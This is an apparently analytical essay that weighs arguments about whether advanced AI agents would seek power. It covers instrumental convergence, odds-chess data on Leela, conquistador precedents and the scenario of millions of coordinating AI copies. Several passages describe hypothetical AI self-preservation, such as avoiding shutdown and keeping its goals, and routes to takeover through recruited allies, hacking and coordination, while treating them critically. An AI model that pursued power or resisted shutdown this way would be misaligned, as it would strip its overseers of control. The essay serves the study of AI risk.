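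Both conditions matter, as you can see by adding a third option to the example. Suppose the agent can also try to take complete control. If it succeeds, it gets its favourite outcome, and if it fails, it gets its least favourite. With a probability of success q, the attempt has an expected utility of q. The easy-to-please agent never tries unless success is certain, because the veto already gives it everything it wants. The hard-to-please agent tries if q is above 3/5. If m is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the share of all agents that would try is:

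| Chance of success | Share of agents that try |
|---|---|
| 60% or less | 0% |
| 70% | 40% |
| 90% | 80% |

These percentages come from an invented example, and a milder penalty for failure would raise them. But in other cases too, an agent can seek power when it would probably succeed and not when it would probably fail, without any change in its goals. Past restraint is therefore poor evidence about what an agent would do with better chances. If every agent in the example had a 50% chance of success, none would try, and an observer would learn nothing about which ones would try at 90%.

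Tarsney contrasts this with a world much like today's, where many powers compete and none can hope for anything close to absolute power. He thinks instrumental convergence may be of fairly little help in predicting what AI agents will do in such a world. So the forecast is strongest if AI agents are as capable as the people who worry about them expect.

### Useful is not the same as pursued

The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that people run together three claims:

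- *Goal realization*: some things, such as power, would increase an agent's chance of achieving its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- *Goal pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic goal pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Bostrom's definition moves in a single sentence from the claim that certain things would help agents achieve their goals to the claim that agents are likely to pursue those things. Thorstad illustrates the gap between these claims with money. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. It is an even bigger step to claim that agents would pursue such things to a catastrophic degree.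 Most people want to be paid, but very few want to rule the world, and Thorstad thinks this is partly because they find the idea unappealing.

Gallow makes a similar point about becoming a billionaire. The money would help him, but he isn't likely to pursue it, because he values his time more and would probably fail. Some people have replied that a superintelligence could acquire power with far fewer drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the superintelligence's desires, which the orthogonality thesis forbids. He is right about drawbacks such as lost time, which some agents might not mind. But he also says that the chance of failure affects whether something is worth pursuing, and greater ability can reduce that chance whatever the agent wants. A narrower version of the reply therefore still holds, and it is essentially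 Tarsney's point about near-absolute power.

To test goal pursuit directly, Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are a random draw from all possible desires. In any one-off choice between two acts, her desires are exactly as likely to favour one as the other. He does find three biases when there are more options or when one choice leads to another:

- Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance.
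- She will often be more likely to keep her present desires than to change them.
- She is more likely to choose acts that allow her more choices later.

The bias towards later choices can be large. Suppose Sia sees ten prizes one at a time and can take one or wait for the next. She will take the first prize only if she prefers it to all the others, so she has a 90% chance of waiting. Gallow denies that this bias amounts to seeking survival or power, though it looks like the tendency Turner and colleagues describe. In one of his examples, Sia can choose a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a 1-in-6 chance of dying and face the same choice again if she survives. Other things being equal, she is likely to play, because roulette leads to more choices. He adds that getting rid of people might reduce the number of choices she faces, since other agents tend to force decisions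 on her.

Gallow finds the bias towards keeping one's desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Suppose Sia's new desires would make her pick *a* over *b*. Changing her desires would then leave her with *a*, while keeping them would let her pick whichever she now prefers. Two of the three possible results involve keeping her desires, so if she has no systematic preference for any of the three, she will keep her desires two times in three. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), a paper by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue a goal it has. That may be correct about what rationality requires, but an agent built to maximise expected utility would still behave as Gallow calculates, because it chooses while it still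 has its old desires.

Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People who pick a number between one and a billion rarely choose 500,000,000, even though they choose it more often than 456,034. He concludes that the thesis contains some truth but gives only weak support to the idea that catastrophe is the default outcome.

### Counting possible futures

Thorstad has a separate objection to Turner and colleagues' way of counting. He replaces the switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in forever but never leave, doing only something harmless like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything on offer elsewhere, so by the theorem most arrangements of rewards favour going there. If real agents would go there, people could make them harmless by offering them a Dreamland. If they wouldn't,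 because one sheep-counting state is much like another, then the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent would do, and so a poor reason to expect agents to avoid shutdown.

Tarsney's basic inclusion relation avoids this problem. An agent that enters Dreamland gives up every outcome outside it, so neither choice includes the other and the relation yields no prediction. But his argument about survival assumes that a living agent can get the same outcome as a dead one by doing nothing. Gallow thinks real agents could care about how an outcome comes about, and might see a difference between dying and sitting still. If outcomes are divided that finely, options that follow from different choices never share an outcome, so neither inclusion nor interiority holds between them. That leaves only the bias towards later choices that Gallow describes, which doesn't reliably favour survival.

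Even an agent that does avoid shutdown may not be trying to disempower anyone. Thorstad points out that an agent that puts itself in the best position to achieve its goals might be planning to save the whales. Tarsney agrees that power needn't be zero-sum. He imagines friends ordering a pizza together, all so deferential that any one of them could get any topping by asking. Each friend then has absolute power over the order. But when people want different things and won't give way, one person can be sure of getting her choice only if the others can't block it. So people who disagreed with an agent that had near-absolute power would be unable to stop it. This supports much of the inference from goal pursuit to catastrophic goal pursuit, but only for agents that have a good chance of gaining such power and no strong objection to using it against people.

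### Are trained goals anything like random ones?

Whether AI agents would have such an objection depends on how they get their goals. Thorstad gives the example of a man who can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values these at 1 and −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber. But his upbringing made the swapped values very unlikely, so the fact that a swap would make him a robber doesn't show that he was lucky to turn out decent. If blackmail and murder were also options, there would be more possible sets of values that favour crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one. Thorstad thinks the same applies to an AI system that can learn values, if its developers choose its training reasonably well.

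His opponents largely accept this point. Turner and colleagues say that some arrangements of rewards may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify good ones, but that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney says he hasn't argued that real AI agents will have anything close to random goals. He also considers agents that dislike seeking power for its own sake. He suggests that people who knew nothing about an agent should think such an aversion as likely as an attraction, so it wouldn't change the overall forecast. But developers who train a system to avoid seeking power do know something about it, and how useful that knowledge is depends on how well the training works.

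Tarsney also observes that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. Because a risk can be unacceptable without being likely, this is a fair reply to Thorstad, who asks in a three-part distinction whether agents would be *likely* to go that far. But none of these theorems gives a probability of power-seeking for a system that people have trained.

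Thorstad therefore asks how far training could go wrong. A system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned but harmless. To be dangerous, a system would have to care far too little about whether it disempowers people, or care so much about something else that it would disempower them to get it. He accepts that training can produce unintended goals. One simple agent that learned to open chests with keys went on collecting keys and ignored the chests. He argues that this is much less likely with language models, which have learned from text about almost every area of human life.

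As an illustration, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, and it refused on moral grounds. The refusal is good evidence that the model could recognise what people would object to, but weak evidence about what a more capable agent would do, because Ngo and colleagues expect even misaligned AGIs to understand human preferences, and Thorstad notes that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would have no reason to say so.

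## How large a disadvantage in resources can skill overcome?

An AI system that tried to gain control of a society would probably begin with less money, fewer weapons and fewer allies than its opponents. Whether it could still succeed depends partly on how far skill can make up for a lack of resources. Chess is one way to measure this. In a game at *odds*, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. If the two players then score equally over many games, the missing pieces are worth about as much as the difference in skill.

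### Games without a knight, a rook or a queen

The largest body of data comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program that plays far better than any person. Volunteers run several versions of it on the website Lichess, each of which starts without certain pieces. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster (the highest title in chess), tunes these versions and runs them on his home computers. He announced in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that they had passed a million games on 6 December 2025. By his estimate, a missing knight is 3 times as large a handicap as one particular missing pawn, a missing rook 4 times and a missing queen 8 times.

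Kaufman has also estimated how strong a person must be to break even against Leela:

| Leela starts without | Blitz (5 minutes each, plus 3 seconds a move) | Classical (90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move) |
|---|---|---|
| a knight | 3200 | 2600 |
| a rook | 3050 | 2400 |
| the queen | 2550 | – |

The blitz estimates date from March 2025 and use Lichess ratings. The classical ones come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* and use the ratings of FIDE, the international chess federation. Lichess ratings run well above FIDE's, so the two columns can't be compared directly. In March 2025 only a few people had a Lichess blitz rating above 3000, and Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, had 3131. Kaufman estimated that Carlsen would lose a blitz match if Leela played without a knight, and that perhaps five people in the world would win one if it played without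 a rook. If Leela played without its queen, a player with a FIDE rating of 2400 should have come out ahead and one with 2300 should have come out behind.

Results against the best players are roughly consistent with this. In May 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's strongest blitz players, played 16 games against LeelaKnightOdds, a chess engine that started each game without one of its knights. He had three minutes per game plus two seconds per move. *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that he won one, drew two and lost 13. Other members of the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Nakamura then lost 9.5 to 4.5 when Leela started without a rook, even though he had the first move in eight of the 14 games.

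From February to the end of 2025, Leela's full blitz record at rook odds against top-50 grandmasters was 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses. Its opponents had an average rating of 2714. Leela scored 75%, which corresponds to an advantage of about 195 points under the Elo formula, so without a rook it performed like a player rated 2909.

*Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes a $300 prize that Kaufman offered in March 2026 to the first strong titled player to win a 30-game blitz match against a version of Leela that gives up its queen in exchange for one of the opponent's knights. With three minutes per game and no extra time, Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, mostly against International Masters, the title below grandmaster. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed before Jeffery Xiong, who has a FIDE blitz rating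 above 2700, won 20 to 14 despite a losing record on his first day. In the next challenge, Leela started without both knights, which Kaufman considered a slightly larger handicap, and games went back to three minutes with no extra time.

### Why a stronger chess program can be worse at odds

Ordinary chess programs do much worse than Leela when they start with a missing piece. *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, an experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, pitted its author, a weak club player rated about 1100, against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. With a rook's advantage, he needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win. Leela beats grandmasters at the same odds.

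A reader commenting on *When do brains beat brawn in chess* explained that ordinary programs choose moves by assuming the opponent will reply perfectly. When the program is a rook down, every move loses against a perfect opponent, so it has little reason to prefer a move that sets the opponent a difficult problem over one that doesn't.

Suppose a quiet move gives you a 5% chance of winning. A trap loses at once if the opponent sees through it, but a person would miss it 30% of the time, and you would then win 80% of the games. The trap therefore gives you a 24% chance of winning against a person (0.3 × 0.8). A program that assumes the opponent always finds the right answer would put that chance at zero and play the quiet move.

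Leela's developers first dealt with this by adjusting the program's settings so that it assumed a weaker opponent. Then they trained new networks by having Leela play without a piece against programs that imitate human players, such as Maia. Kolby Mcgowan, who generated many of these games, explained in the discussion with Kaufman that the two sides never swap colours. The network therefore learns to play at a disadvantage with one colour and like a human with the other, which helps the search look for moves that people tend to miss. Each network needed between 100,000 and 500,000 games, and would have needed millions more if the developers hadn't started from a network that was already strong.

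The third change was to the search itself. When Leela considers a move, it looks at possible replies, then at its own next moves, and so on. The longer it looks, the more it concentrates on the opponent's best replies, until the imagined opponent no longer makes human mistakes. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, stops this from happening. After a set number of looks at an opponent's position, the program freezes the proportions in which it has been considering the replies and draws later replies from those fixed proportions. It goes on improving its own moves while the imagined opponent stays fallible. Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

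| Positions examined per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Increasing an ordinary search from 800 positions to 20,000 made the program worse at beating this opponent, although it would have made the program better at normal chess. Joshi reports that the new method added about 150 Elo points against people online.

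The gains were large. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) compares a specially trained Leela with Komodo Dragon, an earlier program. At knight odds, Komodo had won 3, drawn 8 and lost 10 games against grandmasters, while Leela won 14, drew 2 and lost 2 against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes per game and 10 seconds per move. At queen odds, an early version of Leela played at a Lichess rating of about 1800 in games of moderate length (Leela Chess Zero, *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*). Kaufman's blitz figure of 2550 isn't on quite the same scale, but hundreds of points of the improvement must be real.

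This makes it harder to treat skill as a single quantity that can be exchanged for resources. Winning at odds takes knowledge of the mistakes a particular kind of opponent makes, and greater general chess strength didn't supply that knowledge. A highly capable AI system might also have a good model of people, but we would need evidence of that separate from its ability at, say, mathematics.

Leela also needs its opponents to make mistakes. In the discussion in *Queen for Knight challenge* (Whittington, 2026), Graham Laight argued that the odds versions can't win, or even draw, unless the person blunders. This is surely right when Leela is missing a queen, since a perfect player with that advantage would always win. But people do blunder, and they blunder more in difficult positions. Kaufman said in the same discussion that many games end with a simple mistake only because the human had already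 used up most of his time on earlier problems.

### What more time does for the person

Christopher Whittington, a chess programmer, objected that blitz games prove nothing because players too easily overlook something. He asked for games of 30 minutes or an hour. Kaufman agreed that Leela's performance would be several hundred points lower at long time limits. He said that a strong grandmaster playing blitz isn't much better than a typical 2200-rated player with half an hour.

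An event in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025 was a more careful test. Nineteen players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, with prize money for wins and draws. Most played on real boards in the same club, which made cheating difficult. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on one computer. In 31 games at rook odds, it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents with an average rating of 2166, a performance of 2321. Longer games lowered its rook-odds performance by nearly 600 points, from 2909 in blitz. Kaufman says the usual difference between the two speeds in human play is around 500.

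Players had to be extremely accurate to beat Leela in Jerusalem. Nobody won with an accuracy below 97% on Lichess, which scores moves by comparing them with Stockfish's, and some people lost with 90% to 92%. Kaufman describes Leela as gradually reducing its disadvantage until one serious error by its opponent makes the game close, then usually winning through the opponent's smaller errors. Of the 17 rook-odds players, 12 were aged between 12 and 23, so the official ratings probably understated the field's strength.

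Strong grandmasters can still compete with Leela at knight odds in classical chess. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) discusses a match in January 2025 that Benjamin won with two wins, one loss and five draws. Kaufman reported in the same discussion that the next day Fabiano Caruana, then second in FIDE's rankings, lost by 8.5 to 0.5 in blitz at the same odds. Kaufman thought Nakamura's match at knight odds would have been about even with 10 minutes per game plus five seconds per move, which over 40 moves gives each player roughly three times as long as Nakamura had.

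In chess, the handicap that skill can overcome depends on how much time the players have and how strong the weaker player is. In blitz, removing a rook from the chess engine Leela isn't enough to save most of the world's best players from losing, but removing its queen is. With classical time controls, a knight is enough for players rated above about 2600, and a rook for those above about 2400. Leela's performance also falls steeply with larger handicaps. In five classical games without either knight, its performance rating was only 1743. Kaufman suspects that underrated children among its opponents lowered this figure and that the true break-even rating is closer to 2000, which is still 600 points below his estimate for one knight.

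Data on still larger handicaps is less reliable. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* collects Lichess games in which Leela started without, for example, a queen and a rook. Its author suspects that the results flatter Leela, because people who start winning stop playing or choose a harder handicap, while people who lose keep trying. Leela's quick moves may also tempt people to hurry. A commenter added that people may resign too readily when nothing is at stake and they can immediately play again. These effects may make the author's rough estimates of Leela's strength a couple of hundred points too high.

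Another commenter, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess in his life, beat Leela after about nine attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. He exchanged pieces whenever he could. With only a few left, Leela had few possible moves, and he could check that he was safe against each one. The LessWrong experimenter's only win against Stockfish also came after he had exchanged most of the pieces. Kaufman explains that Leela avoids exchanges because being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4. Better search is a larger advantage when there are more possible moves to search.

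Some people do better against Leela by blocking the position. Pablo Ignacio Restrepo, an amateur with a Lichess rating of 2082, posted three draws at rook odds in the discussion of Nakamura's match. He locked the pawns together and then moved his king back and forth between two squares while Leela tried to break through. One of these games lasted 125 moves. Leela tends to allow draws when it is far behind, so these games are not evidence that anyone could do this reliably. Still, they show that stopping a stronger opponent from winning is easier than beating it, and people facing a power-seeking AI system might only need to stop it from winning.

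### What the board leaves out

*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* recommends playing against Leela to anyone who believes that structural advantages usually beat intelligence. Doing so is a good way to correct the strongest form of that belief. But the games differ from a struggle for control of a society, in some ways that make skill matter more in that struggle and others that make it matter less.

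Practice is the largest difference. Before facing its human opponents, Leela had played hundreds of thousands of training games from nearly the same starting position, and losing them did it no harm. An AI system couldn't try to take over a country 100,000 times and learn from each failure. It could practise persuading people or breaking into computers, but it would have to combine those skills in a situation it had never faced, against people who could respond to a failed attempt by shutting it down.

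Kaufman refused to pay the prize to anyone suspected of using a chess program. That rule makes sense for a competition, but people resisting an AI in the real world wouldn't accept it. A person with an extra rook and a copy of Stockfish would almost certainly beat Leela. How reassuring this is depends on whether people would have AI systems nearly as capable as the one they were resisting, and whether those systems would be on their side.

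Other restrictions help the human player. Leela can't hide its pieces, recruit its opponent's pieces, wait several years for a better moment or talk the opponent into giving back the rook. The human also knows from the first move that he has an opponent.

### Three conquests

Recruitment was decisive in the best-known historical examples of small forces defeating large ones. Kokotajlo (2020) uses three of these examples in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* to argue that an AI system might gain control of the world from a small beginning. He points out that he isn't a historian, and his summaries rely on Wikipedia.

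Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and over 200,000 lived in its capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés entered the city as a guest, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him. The governor of Cuba then sent a Spanish force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him, and Cortés had to march to the coast to fight it. He surprised it, defeated it and added the survivors to his army. When the people of Tenochtitlan rebelled, he fled with heavy losses, found shelter in the city of Tlaxcala and organised a general uprising against the Aztecs. He returned in 1521 and took the capital. The Spanish later broke their treaties with their allies and ruled the whole region.

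Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He approached the emperor with a promise of peace, ambushed his retinue and took him hostage. After murdering the emperor, he allied with some of the Inca generals and governed through puppet rulers. One of these, Manco Inca, escaped and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but failed to retake the capital. The Spanish didn't gain complete control until 1572.

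Afonso de Albuquerque had the more limited goal of taking over the trade of the Indian Ocean by seizing its strategic ports. He helped the king of Portugal plan this in 1506 and, according to Kokotajlo, had done it by 1513. He usually had about 1,000 European soldiers.

Kokotajlo thinks technology explains only part of this. Steel armour, horses and guns gave Cortés and Pizarro an advantage in battle, but their soldiers could still be killed and their gunpowder was limited. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered the country if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and left, even though they would have known it much better than Cortés did. He suggests that the conquerors also succeeded through skill in strategy and diplomacy, because they knew whom they could win over and when they could get away with breaking their word.

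### Disease, allies and civil war

Historians commonly stress other causes, and Kokotajlo's own account contains most of them:

| | Cortés | Pizarro | Albuquerque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic during the conquest | Yes | Yes | No |
| Divisions he could exploit | Resentment of Aztec rule | Civil war | Local conflicts |
| Opponents had cannons | No | No | Yes, sometimes more than he did |
| What he took | An empire | An empire | Ports |

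Two readers, Matthew Barnett and one who posts as Lucy.ea8, questioned Kokotajlo about the role of disease. He added a caveat that such conquests are possible "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", then withdrew it after reading three long history books. His best evidence against the caveat is Albuquerque, who succeeded without an epidemic or a civil war. But Albuquerque had more support from home, better ships than his opponents and no need to govern the interior. His case shows that a small force can sometimes gain a great deal without the help of disease, but not that Cortés or Pizarro could have taken an empire without it.

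Cortés defeated the Aztecs with the help of many local allies. In the final assault on Tenochtitlan, he had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztecs. The Spanish therefore made up roughly 1% of their own side, and the two armies may have been about equal in size. A large coalition defeated the empire, not 1,000 men alone, and the Spanish ended up in charge of that coalition.

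This may be the more worrying version for the argument about AI. Kokotajlo suggests imagining a conflict between two groups of people, only one of which has AI advisers. The group with advisers wins, and the advisers somehow end up as the real rulers. An AI system that could do this wouldn't need its own army at the start, but it would need people with grievances who thought they were using it, as many of Cortés's allies presumably thought they were using him.

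### Intelligence, technology or luck?

None of this is direct evidence about intelligence, because there is no reason to think the Spanish and Portuguese were more intelligent than the people they conquered. Kokotajlo doesn't claim they were, and attributes their diplomatic skill mainly to experience. Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent more than a century taking ports and building forts around Africa. The Inca emperor had no similar experience of men who would kidnap him at a meeting. To apply this to AI, Kokotajlo has to suppose that greater intelligence could give an AI the same advantage that experience gave the conquerors, and he says only that perhaps it could.

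Luck can't be the whole explanation either. Kokotajlo argues that three such conquests by men from the same small region, within a few decades, point to a common cause. He had never heard of Albuquerque when he began writing, but he predicted a third case from the first two and went looking for it. That is better evidence than three cases picked from all of history, though a search for successful conquerors still leaves out those who failed.

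The career of Pánfilo de Narváez, who commanded the force sent to arrest Cortés, casts doubt on Kokotajlo's further claim that the conquistadors had few failures to set against their successes. In 1528 Narváez led about 300 men into Florida, with much the same weapons that Cortés had used. Four of them reached Mexico, eight years later. Florida had no rich capital to seize and no emperor to take hostage, so Spanish weapons and experience were worth much less there. Albuquerque's attack on Aden in 1513 also failed, which left the Red Sea trade outside Portuguese control.

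Narváez's defeat in Mexico is nevertheless some of the better evidence for skill. He had about twice as many men as Cortés and similar equipment, so neither numbers nor technology can explain why he lost. Good judgment, surprise and luck could all have contributed, and we can't tell from one battle how much each mattered. Leela's results are easier to interpret because Lichess records both its wins and its losses. Kokotajlo claims only that a small force can *occasionally* conquer a large part of the world, and three cases are enough to support that. To say how often such attempts succeed, someone would also have to count the failed expeditions, like the one in Florida.

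## Does greater intelligence bring power outside games?

Results in odds chess show how far skill can make up for missing pieces, and the conquistadors owed much of their success to allies and experience. Neither case shows that an agent gains power over a society by becoming more intelligent. Ngo and colleagues cover this step in one sentence, where they write that we should expect highly intelligent agents to be very effective at achieving their goals and cite a definition of intelligence as support.

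### The definition behind the claim

The definition comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They collected experts' definitions of human intelligence, extracted what these had in common, and arrived at the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula for the intelligence Υ (upsilon) of an agent π:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

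The parts work like this:

- π is the agent. Legg and Hutter treat it as a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. It could be a program or a person pressing buttons.
- μ is an environment, such as a game of chess. It answers each action with an observation and a reward. The environment also sets the goal, because it determines what earns a reward.
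- V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter consider only environments where the total can't exceed 1.
- K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it. Legg and Hutter base this on Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data.

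The sum covers every environment of this kind whose behaviour a computer could simulate.

The weights favour breadth. Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits, so their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1024. A specialist that collects the full reward in the most complex environment and 0.1 in each of the others scores about 0.017. A generalist that collects 0.5 in each of the two simpler environments and nothing in the complex one scores about 0.078. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rate Deep Blue below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward.

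Legg and Hutter say that, by definition, an agent with a high Υ (their measure of intelligence) "must work well over a wide range of environments". The measure doesn't depend on how the agent does this, so a machine that looked up every answer in an impossibly large table would count as intelligent if it solved the problems.

### What the definition leaves open

With this meaning, Ngo and colleagues' sentence is true by definition, so it can't persuade anyone who doubts that an AGI would achieve its goals in a wide range of environments.

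Nobody can settle the matter by measuring Υ, because no program can compute K exactly. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) looked for a workable substitute and acknowledged that building a practical test isn't straightforward. Researchers also disagree about the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

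Even an exact score would be weak evidence of how well an agent would do in our world. Suppose the shortest description of some environment takes 1,000 bits, about as much as a text message of 125 characters. Its weight is then 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301). Since V can't exceed 1, an agent that failed completely there would lose at most about 10^(−301) from its score. An environment with particular governments, banks and armies would presumably take far more than 1,000 bits to describe. An agent could therefore have a very high Υ and still be very bad at politics.

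Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would score much higher on their measure of intelligence than some machine-learning programs, since much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from the senses. Humans control the planet, yet they might not score highest on the measure that is supposed to explain why intelligent agents are effective.

A high average also isn't enough to predict who wins a war or an election. Success depends on how capable an agent's opponents are, and two sides with the same high Υ can't both win.

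Greater intelligence does not guarantee success on any one occasion. Legg and Hutter give the example of a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who says yes gets the note, and one who says no does not. After twelve rounds, an intelligent player has learned to say yes. On the thirteenth, the man shoots anyone who says yes. A less intelligent player who had not noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence means choosing the actions most likely to succeed given what the agent knows. An AI system's first attempt to seize power could resemble the thirteenth round, because its experience with other tasks might not prepare it for what is different about this one.

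### People and chimpanzees

People who argue that intelligence brings power outside games usually point to the human position among species. Nielsen (2025) summarises the argument in *ASI existential risk*: chimpanzees ought to be wary of people, so people ought to be wary of creating something more capable than themselves. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, but their survival depends largely on what people do with their forests, which is hard to explain without reference to human intelligence.

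The main rival explanation is cumulative culture, the knowledge and tools that each generation inherits and adds to. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich is its best-known defender. For example, the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved in central Australia in 1861, in country where the Yandruwandha people lived permanently. They ate nardoo, a local plant, but apparently didn't know how to prepare it safely. There is no reason to think they were less intelligent than the Yandruwandha. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha fed him.

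The timing also supports the cultural explanation. People with brains about as large as ours have existed for at least 200,000 years, and for most of that time they were few and had simple tools. Nearly all the growth in human power came in the last 10,000 years, without any comparable change in the brain. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) reports a stronger version from the economist E. Glen Weyl: superintelligence, meaning a collective system rather than a machine that thinks by itself, has existed for thousands of years.

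If culture explains human power, an AI system would have to outdo the accumulated knowledge and organisation of billions of people to gain control. Thinking better than any one person wouldn't be enough. This is a serious problem for scenarios in which a single AI system quickly outwits everybody.

But the cultural explanation is only partly reassuring. Chimpanzees have had as long as people to build a culture and have built very little, so some mental difference must have made human culture possible. AI systems also don't start out as ignorant as Burke and Wills. Developers train them on much of what people have written, and one copy can pass on what it learns to others far faster than a teacher can. They would lack knowledge that nobody has written down, which can be important in a laboratory or a government office. If the cultural explanation is right, the intelligence of one system matters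 less, and the number of systems and how well they share knowledge matter more.

People's power over chimpanzees shows that a large mental advantage can bring control over a species that isn't guarding against it. It is weaker evidence about what happens when the other side resists, because chimpanzees didn't build the first people, control their food supply or study them before releasing them. People have the equivalent advantages over AI systems, at least at first.

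### From intelligence to particular skills

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made the link between intelligence and power more specific by listing strategically useful skills, which he called "cognitive superpowers". Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, summarises them in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on his blog, Cold Takes. The last column below shows what each skill would need from the rest of the world, and is an addition to Bostrom's list.

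| Skill | What it could bring | What it would still depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Improving AI systems | Greater ability at everything else | Computing power and experiments |
| Hacking | Control of other people's machines | Flaws that defenders haven't fixed |
| Manipulating people | Allies with money or authority | People who are open to persuasion |
| Making money | Equipment and hired help | Customers, and banks that accept the money |
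| Planning | Fewer attempts that people could detect and stop | Good information about opponents |
| Developing weapons | Military force | Materials and factories |

This argument is better than the one from the definition, because researchers can test how well a system hacks or persuades without first agreeing on what intelligence is. The skills also support each other. For example, someone who can hack into a company's email will find it easier to manipulate its managers.

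But a system needn't have all six. It could be brilliant at mathematics and bad at manipulating people, just as ordinary chess programs are bad at odds games. In Bostrom's scenario, the AI system eventually gains the other abilities through its own research on AI. That is plausible for hacking, since a program can practise on copies of real software. It is less clearly plausible for manipulation, because research alone might not reveal how a particular minister would react to a threat.

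### Three hundred million copies

Karnofsky thinks AI systems could be dangerous without superpowers. He imagines systems that can do roughly what a person working remotely from a computer can do, and argues that if they coordinated against humanity, the danger would come from their numbers. Developing such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever developed it would already have enough to run a vast number of copies.

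He adapts his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and counts computing in single arithmetic operations:

1. Training the system takes 10^30 operations.
2. Running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second.
3. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds.
4. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so this is about 300 million years.
5. If the training took a year, the same machines could instead spend a year running about 300 million copies at once.

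That is more than 1,000 times Google's staff and about 6% of the world's working-age population, which Karnofsky puts at 5 billion. He thinks the copies could then research how to run more copies on the same machines and earn money to rent more hardware, until there were billions of them.

The result depends heavily on the two starting figures. If training took a tenth as many operations and each copy needed ten times as many, there would be about 3 million copies. Karnofsky chose assumptions under which such a system arrives around 2036, and says that Cotra's central assumptions would give even more copies, but at a later date. In the more recent *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects the resources used for training to be enough to run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Two million copies at 50 times human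 speed could do as much thinking in a day as 100 million people, so the two estimates are fairly close. Amodei adds that the copies may have to wait for the physical world, or the software they use, to respond.

A group's size doesn't give it power unless its members coordinate. Around 1900, fewer than 200,000 British people ruled nearly 300 million people in India, directly or through local princes. Karnofsky assumes that the AI systems coordinate, and says only that they would have many ways to do so, such as emailing each other.

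Copies of the same system would have much in common, which is one reason to expect them to coordinate. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that if a handful of companies each ran a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, about ten minds would decide almost everything. This is plausible if every copy wants the same thing to happen in the world. But copies with identical training could still conflict if each cared about its own survival or its own user's instructions. They would also share weaknesses. Because they would vary less in character than 300 million human conspirators, a question that tricked one copy into revealing a plot would probably work on the others.

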